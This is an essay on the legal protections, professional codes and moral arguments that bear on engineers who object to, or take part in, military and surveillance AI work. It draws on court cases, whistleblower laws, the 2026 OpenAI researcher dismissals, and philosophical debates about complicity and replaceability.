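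Religious objectors have more legal protection. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness in Indiana, made sheet steel for industry until his employer closed his department and moved him to one that built turrets for tanks. He quit, and in 1981 the US Supreme Court held that the state could not deny him unemployment benefits. Thomas had said he would be willing to produce steel that somebody else might make into a tank, and the court declined to judge whether this distinction was reasonable. The ruling did not get him his old job back, but federal law does require employers to accommodate religious beliefs unless this causes undue hardship. Official guidelines extend the rule to moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. A committed secular pacifist might therefore qualify, though an engineer who accepts some weapons and rejects a particular contract would have more difficulty.

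In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act gives some protection to engineers who object together. It covers concerted activity, meaning action that employees take together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so a team leader who signs a petition may have no protection.

It is less clear whether the act covers objections to how a product is used. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed employees to campaign on matters beyond their own workplace, such as the minimum wage, but it warned that some causes are too remote from their interests as employees. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, applied that limit to nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. It denied them protection because they had made the call on the residents'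 behalf. Engineers who protest on behalf of people in another country's war are in much the same position.

Employees are more likely to be legally protected if they ask for something that affects their own jobs, such as a transfer, the right to decline military assignments or the right to know who the customer is, than if they only object on moral grounds. The National Labor Relations Board's rulings also change as presidents appoint new members, so lawyers cannot advise a petition's organisers with much confidence. Some of the employees Google dismissed over Project Nimbus in 2024 filed complaints with the board.

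### Whistleblowing and classified work

Engineers who report a danger rely on a different set of laws. California protects any employee who tells the government or a superior about something they reasonably believe violates the law. This protection is little help to engineers who object to legal work, which includes much military AI work.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protection for employees of large AI developers who report certain dangers that break no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the law's threshold, which requires a "catastrophic" danger involving more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who the law protects. The final text covers only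 employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers.

SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and for military work this exclusion matters more than either of these provisions. Suppose a safety researcher warns California's attorney general that the Pentagon is using a general-purpose model to choose targets and that the model is likely to cause mass civilian deaths. If that use is lawful, the researcher cannot rely on the catastrophic-risk provision.

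Sayidali and two colleagues argue that federal law leaves similar gaps because its protections for private employees mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. They favour the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 and which would cover reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections, this time including contractors. Sayidali and colleagues are campaigning for stronger protection, but they are right on their main point that an engineer who sees a danger should not have to find a statute it violates before warning the government.

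A law with a similar standard already protects employees of defence contractors from reprisals if they report a violation of law related to a Pentagon contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract or a responsible manager at their own company, but the law does not protect disclosures to journalists. An engineer who found that a detector regularly mistook farm workers for soldiers could make a reasonable claim under this law. The employer could reply that "public" means only the American public, a question the statute does not settle.

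Engineers on classified projects have even fewer options. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to give national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it, and American courts have not accepted a public interest defence. Cleared engineers can take concerns to an inspector general or, by set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees. Those bodies may well investigate an illegal programme, but they are unlikely to stop a lawful one because an engineer thinks it immoral. The Q Industries engineers, whom ACM considered justified in warning the public, would risk prison if their warning contained classified information.

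### Google's lifetime clause and British law

Companies also silence people by contract. A confidentiality agreement covers secrets, while a non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even if it uses only public facts. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little help.

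Google had a lifetime clause too. It became a public issue in autumn 2026 when Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned from Google DeepMind over the company's military work, criticised Google despite the clause. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she said she had always been prepared to be dismissed, but "being sued by Google is different". In early November a Google executive told the company's British staff that it would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it.

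Google also changed the terms for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that researchers were still demanding changes to the older agreements. Their caution is understandable, because a promise not to enforce a clause leaves it in the contract, where it may still deter a former employee who cannot afford a lawyer to find out whether the promise is binding. The change also does not release anyone from keeping Google's secrets.

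British law would already have overridden the clause in some cases. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe reveals a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety, provided they reasonably believe the disclosure is in the public interest. The act applies even if the wrongdoing takes place abroad, and it voids any contract term that forbids a protected disclosure. It sets stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling the employer or a regulator, and it does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act.

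But much criticism of military contracts reveals no new information. A former engineer who argues from published reports that Google should leave Project Nimbus is expressing a moral opinion, whereas the whistleblowing rules cover disclosures of information. Google's reversal therefore removed a threat to such critics that the statute probably left in place.

DeepMind's London staff have some other advantages over colleagues in California. After a qualifying period, a British employer needs a fair reason to dismiss them. They also have easier access to a union. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reports that Prospect secured the right to speak to Google's British staff days after new rules on workplace access took effect. However, a lawful strike must mainly concern matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. British engineers who want to strike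 over a military contract therefore face a problem similar to that of American petitioners, and they too would do better to demand a right to refuse assignments.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A 2026 dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to establish whether an employer has punished a disclosure, though it concerned the safety of AI models rather than military contracts. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI publicly defended the decision a week later.

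OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

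Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also wrote that they feared the company's handling of the affair had discouraged others from disagreeing openly. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

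Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives took up the case on 29 October. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. The three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The lawmakers called them "apparent whistleblowers" but also asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared and with whom, so the lawmakers did not yet have the facts that would decide the matter.

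Disappearing messages are consistent with either account, because people use them both to hide misconduct and to speak candidly without having their words quoted against them later. Even if the researchers are right, a whistleblower statute might not cover them. SB 53 protects reports to certain public authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act on them, but METR and Redwood are private organisations. An engineer who discussed a military contract with an outside expert in the same way might also be unprotected.

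### Does reading the code change decisions?

Because penalties are weak and protection is patchy, a code has to work mainly by influencing engineers' decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested for this influence in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), with 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers who had at least five years' experience.

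Each participant imagined starting as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios on topics such as collecting user data, honesty to customers and reporting a problem. Most of the scenarios were based on questions that programmers had posted online or on an earlier study of business students. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

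The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write the cheating software, and so were 21 of the 56 who had not.

The widest gap was in a scenario about intellectual property, where 71% of the professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those without it. Tested alone, that gap would be statistically significant by the usual standard, which a code with no effect would meet by chance 5% of the time. But the researchers compared 11 scenarios. If the comparisons were independent, a code with no effect would have about a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of meeting that standard at least once. The researchers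 therefore corrected for the number of comparisons by using a stricter standard, and the gap did not meet it.

The correction reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss. If the code raised the share of professionals choosing an option from 50% to 65%, a simple comparison of groups this small would detect the change only about a third of the time, and less often after the correction. The experiment is good evidence that a quick reading of the code does not transform people's decisions, but it leaves open a modest effect that would matter across a profession of millions.

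The result is also limited because the comparison group had just learned that their new employer cared about ethics. The experiment therefore measured what the code adds to a general appeal for good behaviour, and a group that heard nothing about ethics might have answered differently. Participants reported what they intended to do but faced no consequences for their answers, and no scenario involved a weapon, a state secret or a manager insisting on an answer. The students read a draft of the 2018 code because ACM had not finished the final version.

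McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. A 2010 meta-analysis of research on unethical choices at work, by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, offers a possible explanation. It found that having a code mattered little but enforcing it mattered a good deal. If the same is true in software, ACM's code may have had so little effect on developers partly because ACM rarely imposes penalties.

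The Volkswagen scenario produced a more encouraging result. None of the 19 students who mentioned the real scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may be more careful people anyway. Still, the result suggests that a story about engineers who did wrong, and what happened next, may teach more than a list of principles.

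### Codes as education and common ground

Defenders of the codes can accept most of this evidence, because they never expected a single reading to change anyone. In Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*, Gotterbarn called the ACM code "the aspirations and the conscience of the profession". He told Xconomy that ACM now preferred dialogue to punishment and wanted the code to become part of the industry's "ethical ambience". On this view, students absorb the code's ideas through years of courses and case studies, and later think to ask who might get hurt. To test whether such teaching has a lasting effect, an experiment would have to follow people into their careers. In NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn’t Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, Murphy-Hill applauded the decision to update the code even though his team found no effect.

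Employers can also learn from a code what they should not ask of engineers, as in the software engineering code's clauses for managers. ACM treats retaliation against a member who reports a suspected violation in good faith as a breach of its code. These rules bind only managers who belong to the societies, and a complaint about retaliation goes through the same slow procedure as any other. The rules should work best where the codes are definite, as they are on false claims and inadequate testing. The codes do not specify whether an employer may ask engineers to build a weapon.

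The most persuasive defence of the codes is that they help engineers who already object to the work. A code gives them a standard that colleagues with different politics may share, which makes it harder for a manager to dismiss the objection as a private scruple. McNamara and colleagues mention that a code can give engineers a reason to decline unethical work, but the participants in their study answered alone and had nobody to persuade. A code also helps more when the professional society that wrote it will support the engineers who cite it.

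In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit district, which was building an automated railway around San Francisco, dismissed three engineers who had warned that its train control system was unsafe. Later that year a train ran off the end of the line at Fremont. When the engineers sued, the IEEE submitted a brief arguing that an engineer's contract of employment includes a duty to protect the public. The engineers settled, so no court ruled on the argument. The IEEE later restricted its ethics committee from giving members advice or support in ethical disputes, according to ETHW's *IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV*, an account by members who campaigned against the rule. The IEEE's board lifted the restriction in November 2017.

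## Arguments about responsibility for military and surveillance work

The professional codes leave engineers to decide whether to do military work. Some engineers say that how their work is used is not their concern, or that refusing would change nothing. Others argue that they have a duty to help defend their country, and still others that they have a duty to refuse.

### Distance from the harm

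Engineers who make a component are often not involved in its use. Some argue that people are responsible only for harm they can foresee and prevent, and that because the maker of a general-purpose component can do neither, responsibility belongs to whoever builds or uses the finished system. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) quotes an engineer who compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. He said he did not know how he could stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun".

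Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. They traced the view that responsibility lies elsewhere largely to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work. Modularity is sound engineering, because nobody can keep every detail of a large system in mind, but it also encourages engineers to treat the people who supply or use their module as outside their job. A researcher who had found a better way to tune models called its possible applications "endless" and saw no particular risk in it. Someone who built translation demos thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Widder and Richmond Wong later wrote in *Thinking Upstream* (2023) that developers early in the supply chain think their work too general to need ethical scrutiny, while those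 nearer the user feel unequipped to repair the faults they inherit.

Some of the interviewees worked for military customers. The technical lead at a company that built virtual-reality services for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He wanted the company to keep him out of customer conversations altogether. A researcher on military AI worried about measurable biases inside cyber weapons, but less about bias in how customers chose targets.

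The study interviewed only 27 people, some of whom the interviewers found through their own contacts, so it cannot show how common such attitudes are. The technical lead's remark still exposes a weakness in the argument, because he had partly chosen his ignorance. People who avoid finding out what their work involves have a poor excuse when it causes harm.

A better defence of distance relies on the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility for a result when many people each contributed a small part. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem among public officials in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. Suppose a drone kills a farmer. One person mislabelled some training pictures, another set the detector's threshold too low, a third connected the detector to the targeting software, and an officer approved the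 strike in a hurry. Each made at most a small mistake, and nobody alone caused the death. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), organisations can spread responsibility among teams and managers until nobody is answerable for what an AI system does.

People can be to blame for something they did together even when it is hard to say how much blame each deserves. If ten people each knowingly supply a part for a bomb, none of them is innocent just because nine others helped. A researcher quoted in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* said, "It is always individual developers who execute the work."

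But this reply needs a limit, or everyone who ever fixed a bug in TensorFlow would share the blame for a drone strike, as would the company that supplied the electricity. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The proposal is about regulating firms in a supply chain, but it suits individuals too. An engineer who retrains a detector for an air force has a good deal of all four, while a volunteer who fixed a TensorFlow bug contributed but had hardly any knowledge or control. Distance therefore reduces responsibility but does not remove it, and an engineer who learns from a newspaper what the customer is doing can no longer plead ignorance.

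Many engineers seem to feel some responsibility for how others use their work. Acquaintances asked one of Widder and Nafus's interviewees, who worked on a general-purpose framework, whether he was helping drones to kill people. He wondered how far he was involved but felt he could not deny it. Another wanted his employer to tell him where his software was used and why. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), which reviews studies of AI developers, concludes that they feel responsible for more than their assigned role but have no robust community to judge their choices. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven rejected outright the argument that engineers are not responsible for distant uses of their work. Orr and Davis (2020) read their letter as a demand that companies take responsibility for the technology they create and stop leaving ethics to its users.

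### If one engineer refuses, another will do it

Engineers who accept some responsibility may still think that refusing a task is pointless because someone else will do it. This is the replaceability argument, which the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours applied to harmful industries in *The replaceability effect*. On this view, the harm a person does by taking a job is the difference between what happens if they take it and what would have happened otherwise. If someone else would have done just as much harm in the job, that difference is zero. Engineering students and politicians also use the argument. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* mentions that Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, defended arms sales in this way.

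An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. A company is building a detector to help an air force choose targets. If Ana, a careful engineer, works on it, its errors will cause 10 wrongful deaths a year. If a less careful engineer replaces her, its errors will cause 12. If the company cannot fill the job, it will deliver a more limited system that the air force uses less often, and the errors will cause 6. Let p be the chance that the company finds a replacement. If Ana refuses, the expected number of deaths a year is 12p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 6p.

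| Chance of a replacement | Expected deaths a year if Ana refuses | Deaths a year if Ana stays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 10 |
| 80% | 10.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 9 | 10 |
| 0% | 6 | 10 |

Ana saves lives by staying if the chance of a replacement is above two-thirds, but her staying leads to more deaths if the chance is lower. People who use the argument tend to assume the chance is 100%.

80,000 Hours came to doubt that assumption. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that a skilled job often stays empty when a candidate declines it, because no suitable substitute is available. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* adds that many firms hire every qualified person they can find. A recruit to such a firm displaces nobody, which puts Ana in the bottom row of the table.

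Some of the best evidence that engineers who refuse military work are easy to replace comes from a critic of that work. In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, reproached his profession because American companies had never had difficulty recruiting hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers to build weapons, during the Cold War or since. An ordinary programmer at a large contractor is probably easy to replace, but a researcher with a rare skill may not be.

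Replacing an engineer can also leave a vacancy elsewhere. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, called this the iteration effect. One person's decision sets off a chain of replacements, and its consequences include every step. If Ana's replacement leaves a company that makes medical scanners, that company loses an engineer because Ana refused, unless Ana takes the vacant job herself.

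The example also assumes that Ana is careful. The case for staying depends entirely on the difference between her 10 deaths and the replacement's 12, and people are not impartial judges of how much better they are than their colleagues. A tight deadline could also eliminate that difference. The calculation also leaves out engineers who refuse together. The company might replace one detector specialist in a month, but if forty leave in the same week, it is less likely to replace each of them.

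Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the government. Although he was plainly replaceable, Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly. He thought that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that after Hiroshima nobody could assume that giving out scientific information was innocent.

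Wiener admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so he was protesting only "pro forma". But he was glad it was hard to find, because this let him raise the moral issue. He also did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". In *Pure Science*, an article in a Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited utility. That is fair for the missile project, but Wiener also wanted to influence other scientists, and Ana's table has no column for what other engineers do after one of them refuses in public.

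### Taking part in a wrong

Some philosophers think such calculations leave out something more basic, a person's own commitments. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man without such scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, would probably tell George to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as one more quantity to add up, when they are what makes his actions his own.

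Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* makes the point with the example of death camps. Almost anyone who committed atrocities there could truthfully have said that someone else would have done the same in their place, but that did not make the acts permissible.

Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong if they intentionally take part in it, even if their part makes no difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden, where the absence of any single airman would hardly have changed the result. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), instead emphasise whether someone knowingly contributes to another's wrongdoing, and treat complicity as a matter of degree. Lawford-Smith compared the two accounts of complicity for consumers who buy goods made by exploited workers, and found Lepora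 and Goodin's better suited.

Kutz's account and Lepora and Goodin's also lead to different conclusions about some engineers. If the air force's campaign is wrong, Ana is complicit on both accounts, because she joined a project whose purpose is to choose targets. An engineer who maintains cloud storage does not intend to take part in a military campaign, so Kutz's account does not easily apply to her. On Lepora and Goodin's account, she may become complicit if she keeps helping after she learns that an intelligence unit is using the storage to do wrong.

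Christensen replies that selling arms to an oppressive regime can harm its victims through what the sale expresses, and that a second seller adds to this harm instead of just replacing the first. Even a utilitarian could accept this argument, but it applies better to a well-known company that announces a contract than to an anonymous programmer.

MacAskill (2014), a philosopher who defends replaceability reasoning, argues that any moral theory, not just utilitarianism, should treat making a difference as one important consideration. That seems right, and it is hard to see how George could be wholly indifferent to what his rival would do. But people can be complicit only in something wrong. If a war is just and the weapon suits it, George and Ana need no excuse for helping, so the replaceability argument matters only to people who already suspect that the work is wrong.

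### The duty to serve

Many engineers believe that those with the skills to do military work should help, or at least that they do nothing wrong by helping. They argue that a legitimate state must protect its people from attack and needs good weapons to do so. They also argue that in a democracy, elected governments decide when to use force, and a few well-paid engineers should not overrule the voters by withholding a technology. Careful engineers, in their view, also make weapons that are less likely to hit the wrong people.

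Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, in *The Technological Republic* (2025), argue that Silicon Valley's engineers owe something to the country that made their industry possible. Karp has a financial interest in engineers accepting this argument, since he runs Palantir, which sells software to armed forces. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that a state fighting a just war has a duty to use drones if they do the job as well as crewed aircraft, because it should not expose its own soldiers to unnecessary risk. If he is right, someone should build those drones. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't need to shoot first to protect themselves and don't feel fear or a desire for revenge.

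David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a missile-defence project, accepted much of this. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he told Peace Magazine that force was legitimate against people who use or threaten it to impose their will on others. He approved of developing precise weapons that armies could use "without damage to others". He agreed with Einstein that refusing to work on weapons may sometimes put the world in the hands of its worst enemies, and did not rule out working on them in future.

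Parnas nonetheless wanted no more contracts with the American military, which he expected to misuse even reasonable weapons. He would consider work that made smaller countries such as Canada safer. This distinction between countries complicates the duty to serve, because AI companies employ people from all over the world, and an Indian engineer in London has no obvious duty to the Pentagon. Such an engineer could still choose to help an ally or a country under attack, but that would be a judgement about a particular cause rather than a duty to serve.

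Precision does not guarantee fewer deaths either. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an air force carries out 10 strikes a year and each kills four bystanders, 40 in all. A more precise weapon reduces the deaths to one per strike. If commanders are then willing to carry out 50 strikes a year, 50 bystanders die. Defenders of precise weapons can answer that the additional strikes may prevent other deaths, and that crude weapons have seldom kept governments out of wars. An engineer therefore needs to know how the customer chooses targets as well as how accurate the weapon is.

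The democratic part of the argument has serious philosophical support. David Estlund argued in 2007 that soldiers may be obliged to fight even in an unjust war if a democratic process fit to decide the question made an honest mistake. In 2025, the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy* published a symposium on Massimo Renzo's article about political authority and the value of obedience in unjust wars, with Estlund and Kutz among the commentators. Jeff McMahan takes the opposite view in *Killing in War* (2009), arguing that a government's order cannot make it right for a soldier to kill people who have done nothing to lose their right to life.

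Even if Estlund is right, his argument applies to people who are already soldiers. A democracy that relies on volunteers lets its citizens choose other careers, so a programmer who declines a defence job does not overrule the voters any more than a baker who never enlists does. The democratic argument is more persuasive against a company that controls a technology the armed forces cannot get elsewhere, because its unelected directors would then be making defence policy.

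Engineers seem to have a duty to take the job, and not merely permission, only if their country really needs them in particular. They therefore cannot comfortably claim this duty while also arguing that the company would quickly replace them if they refused.

### What engineers are competent to judge

Parnas resigned over whether software could be trusted, a narrower question than whether a war was just. In May 1985 the Pentagon asked him to join a panel on the computing problems of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The panel paid its ten members $1,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*. Parnas, who had advised the military for more than a decade, resigned in June after concluding that nobody could build trustworthy software for the system, partly because its first realistic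 test would be a nuclear war.

Parnas (1985) submitted the essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* with his resignation, and insisted in them that his conclusions did not rest on political or policy judgements. If so, he was giving voters information they needed before they decided, rather than overruling them.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disagreed with such critics. In a draft letter of July 1985, McCarthy (1985) accused scientists of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against the project when they called reliable missile-defence software impossible. In *Statement on SDI for RISKS*, McCarthy (1985) recalled telling a press conference that no principle of computer science ruled out writing and debugging a program for any particular task.

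McCarthy's claim is compatible with Parnas's, because a program may be possible in principle even if nobody has good reason to trust it before its only use in battle. But McCarthy was right to be wary of engineers who present a political objection as a technical one. An engineer who believes that a detector works well and that the war is wrong should say both, because readers who catch experts exaggerating one defect have less reason to believe them about the next.

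### The duty to refuse

Rogaway defends a much wider duty than Parnas's. He argues that scientists and engineers transform society for better or worse, and that they understand their work in ways outsiders cannot. In his view, they should therefore investigate its effects and decide which projects and organisations to refuse, without giving too much weight to their own interests. He wrote after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance, and thought cryptographers had failed the public by treating their field as a set of puzzles.

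Rogaway also worried about military funding. He looked at papers from CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference, that acknowledged outside American funding. Fewer than 15% of them acknowledged money from the Department of Defense from 2000 to 2010, compared with 65% from 2012 to 2015. He believes that researchers adjust their work to a sponsor's aims, and advises them to "think twice, and then again" before accepting military funding. The count shows how dependent the field had become on this money, but not how the money affected its research. Military agencies also helped fund Tor, a network that protects its users from surveillance. Rogaway attributes this to the conflicting aims within any large government.

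The case for AI engineers refusing military and surveillance work relies mainly on distrust of governments. Engineers usually cannot check what an army or intelligence agency does with their software, especially on a classified network, so they have to take the customer's word for how it will be used. Wiener shared this distrust, writing that scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they were least inclined to trust.

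The law also changes more slowly than the technology. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone-location history from a phone company. Federal agencies later bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. When analysts had to sift such data by hand, the labor limited how many people they could follow. A general-purpose model removes much of that labor, so under the same law agencies can follow more people than was practical when legislators wrote the rules.

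Finally, a system can outlast the government that ordered it, so engineers who are right to trust their customer may still build something that its enemies later control. When the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in 2021, they gained control of biometric systems that foreign governments had helped build, Human Rights Watch reported in 2022. The systems held records such as iris scans and fingerprints, including those of people who had worked for the fallen government.

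If any risk of government misuse were enough reason to refuse work, engineers would have to refuse too much. Governments also misuse tax records, yet few people think programmers should refuse to work for a tax office. A future tyrant could inherit an air-defence system, but a country without one could be bombed by a tyrant already in power. Defenders of military work can fairly say that refusing it also has victims, who are harder to identify because they are the people a better defence would have saved.

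The case for refusal is strongest where misuse would be grave and hard to detect or undo. A database of faces remains useful to any later government, including one that wants to find dissidents, while a radar that tracks incoming missiles would help little with that. An engineer could reasonably build the radar and refuse the database. Engineers also have a reason to refuse when their employer could find out what the customer is doing but declines to ask. Uncertainty that is merely hard to resolve does not give them that reason.

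### Staying to influence the work

Engineers with doubts may hope to do more good by staying. They know the system, they hear of problems early, and managers listen to people they rely on. If they leave, the team may have nobody left who would object. Parnas's career supports both this argument and the case for resigning. In 1971 the US Navy asked him to review a new computer design, which he found inept. He took a part-time job at the Naval Research Laboratory while he and its scientists tried to defeat the programme, and after several years they convinced senior officers that it was a waste of money.

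But Parnas's account of the same laboratory shows how such influence can fail. He called it one of the best parts of the defence establishment, yet its staff never discussed broader issues, only technical matters and how to get control of other organisations' funds. Scientists who knew that missile defence would not work as Reagan had described told him that the project was good for their laboratory. Parnas had won an argument about waste, which his superiors already cared about, but an engineer who objects to a programme's purpose has to persuade people whose careers depend on it.

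Some engineers stay and resist quietly. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees, who worked on computer vision, had a client that wanted software to track garment workers' movements. The videos showed shifts running from six in the morning until nine at night, and she feared that the software would record rest breaks as idleness. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. That may have been the kindest outcome available to her, but it is a bad model for weapons work, because an engineer who deliberately works slowly on a targeting detector may leave soldiers with a worse one, and the customer never hears the objection.

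Engineers who resign lose their inside knowledge of the work but can speak more freely. Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts when he criticised missile defence and was surprised that he did not. His departure also received wide press coverage, partly because he had worked on weapons and could not be dismissed as a pacifist. A junior programmer who resigns silently stops taking part but otherwise achieves much less. For that programmer, staying makes sense only with some real means of changing the work, such as authority over testing or a manager who has acted on objections before. Deciding in advance what would be a reason to leave also helps, because people who settle the limit later, one small compromise at a time, can end up defending the project on the grounds that it is good for the laboratory.

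### How the contract changes the answer

Distance from a system's use is a weak excuse for an engineer who knowingly builds it for one military customer. But knowing the customer and the weapon also strengthens the case for doing the work, because the engineer can judge both and can make the weapon more accurate. Engineers can make this judgement without settling whether all military work is right or wrong. One who thinks a country is fighting a just war of defence may have good reason to build its targeting software, and one who thinks the war is unjust has equally good reason to refuse.

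The argument that engineers are too distant from the harm to be responsible for it is stronger for an engineer who maintains a cloud service for thousands of customers. An engineer who does not know about the military customer deserves little blame, and refusing to maintain the storage would harm hospitals as well as the intelligence unit. Responsibility falls mainly on the executives who accept customers and the sales staff who deal with them. One interviewee's company had cancelled a customer's contract over an unethical use of his team's software, which suggests that a supplier can sometimes act on misuse that its engineers could not have foreseen. Once an abuse is known, the engineers' most reasonable demand is that the company investigate it and withdraw the service from the unit responsible. If the company refuses, they have a stronger case for leaving.

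The arguments conflict most sharply over general-purpose models. Refusing all work on such a model because of one military agreement would sacrifice many good uses, and an engineer who improves the model's reasoning seems only slightly complicit in any particular strike. Yet the use of these models is also the hardest to verify, and a supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" term gives up its right to forbid uses that the law does not yet address. Defenders of that term can reply that legislators, not a company's executives, should decide what the armed forces may do. But a democratic government's right to make the law does not oblige suppliers to sell for every lawful purpose.

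Responsibility for a general-purpose model therefore lies mostly with the people who negotiate the contract and those who adapt the model for military users. Engineers who only train it bear less individual responsibility. But they may be the hardest to replace, so their objections to the contract may carry more weight than their small part in any one use would suggest.

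## Technical culture and what engineers say about military work

Engineers cannot object to a military contract, or defend it, until somebody raises the subject, and in many technical workplaces that seldom happens. People who spend all day discussing how to make a system work may hardly mention who will use it. The phrase "We're all nerds here" fairly describes the attitude that anyone who enjoys hard problems is a colleague, whoever pays them. A programmer who tracks seals in shaky aerial video and one who tracks lorries for an air force can happily compare methods, but they seem to leave the question of what the air force does to the lorries to somebody else, such as a lawyer or a politician.

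Caring only about the technical problem has merits. Scientists from countries hostile to each other have often worked together because they cared more about the problem than about each other's governments, and a newcomer with no connections can earn respect by writing good code. This attitude differs from the belief that engineers have a duty to help defend their country, because people with that belief have considered the customer and approve, while someone who cares only about the problem can work for the same customer without deciding whether they approve.

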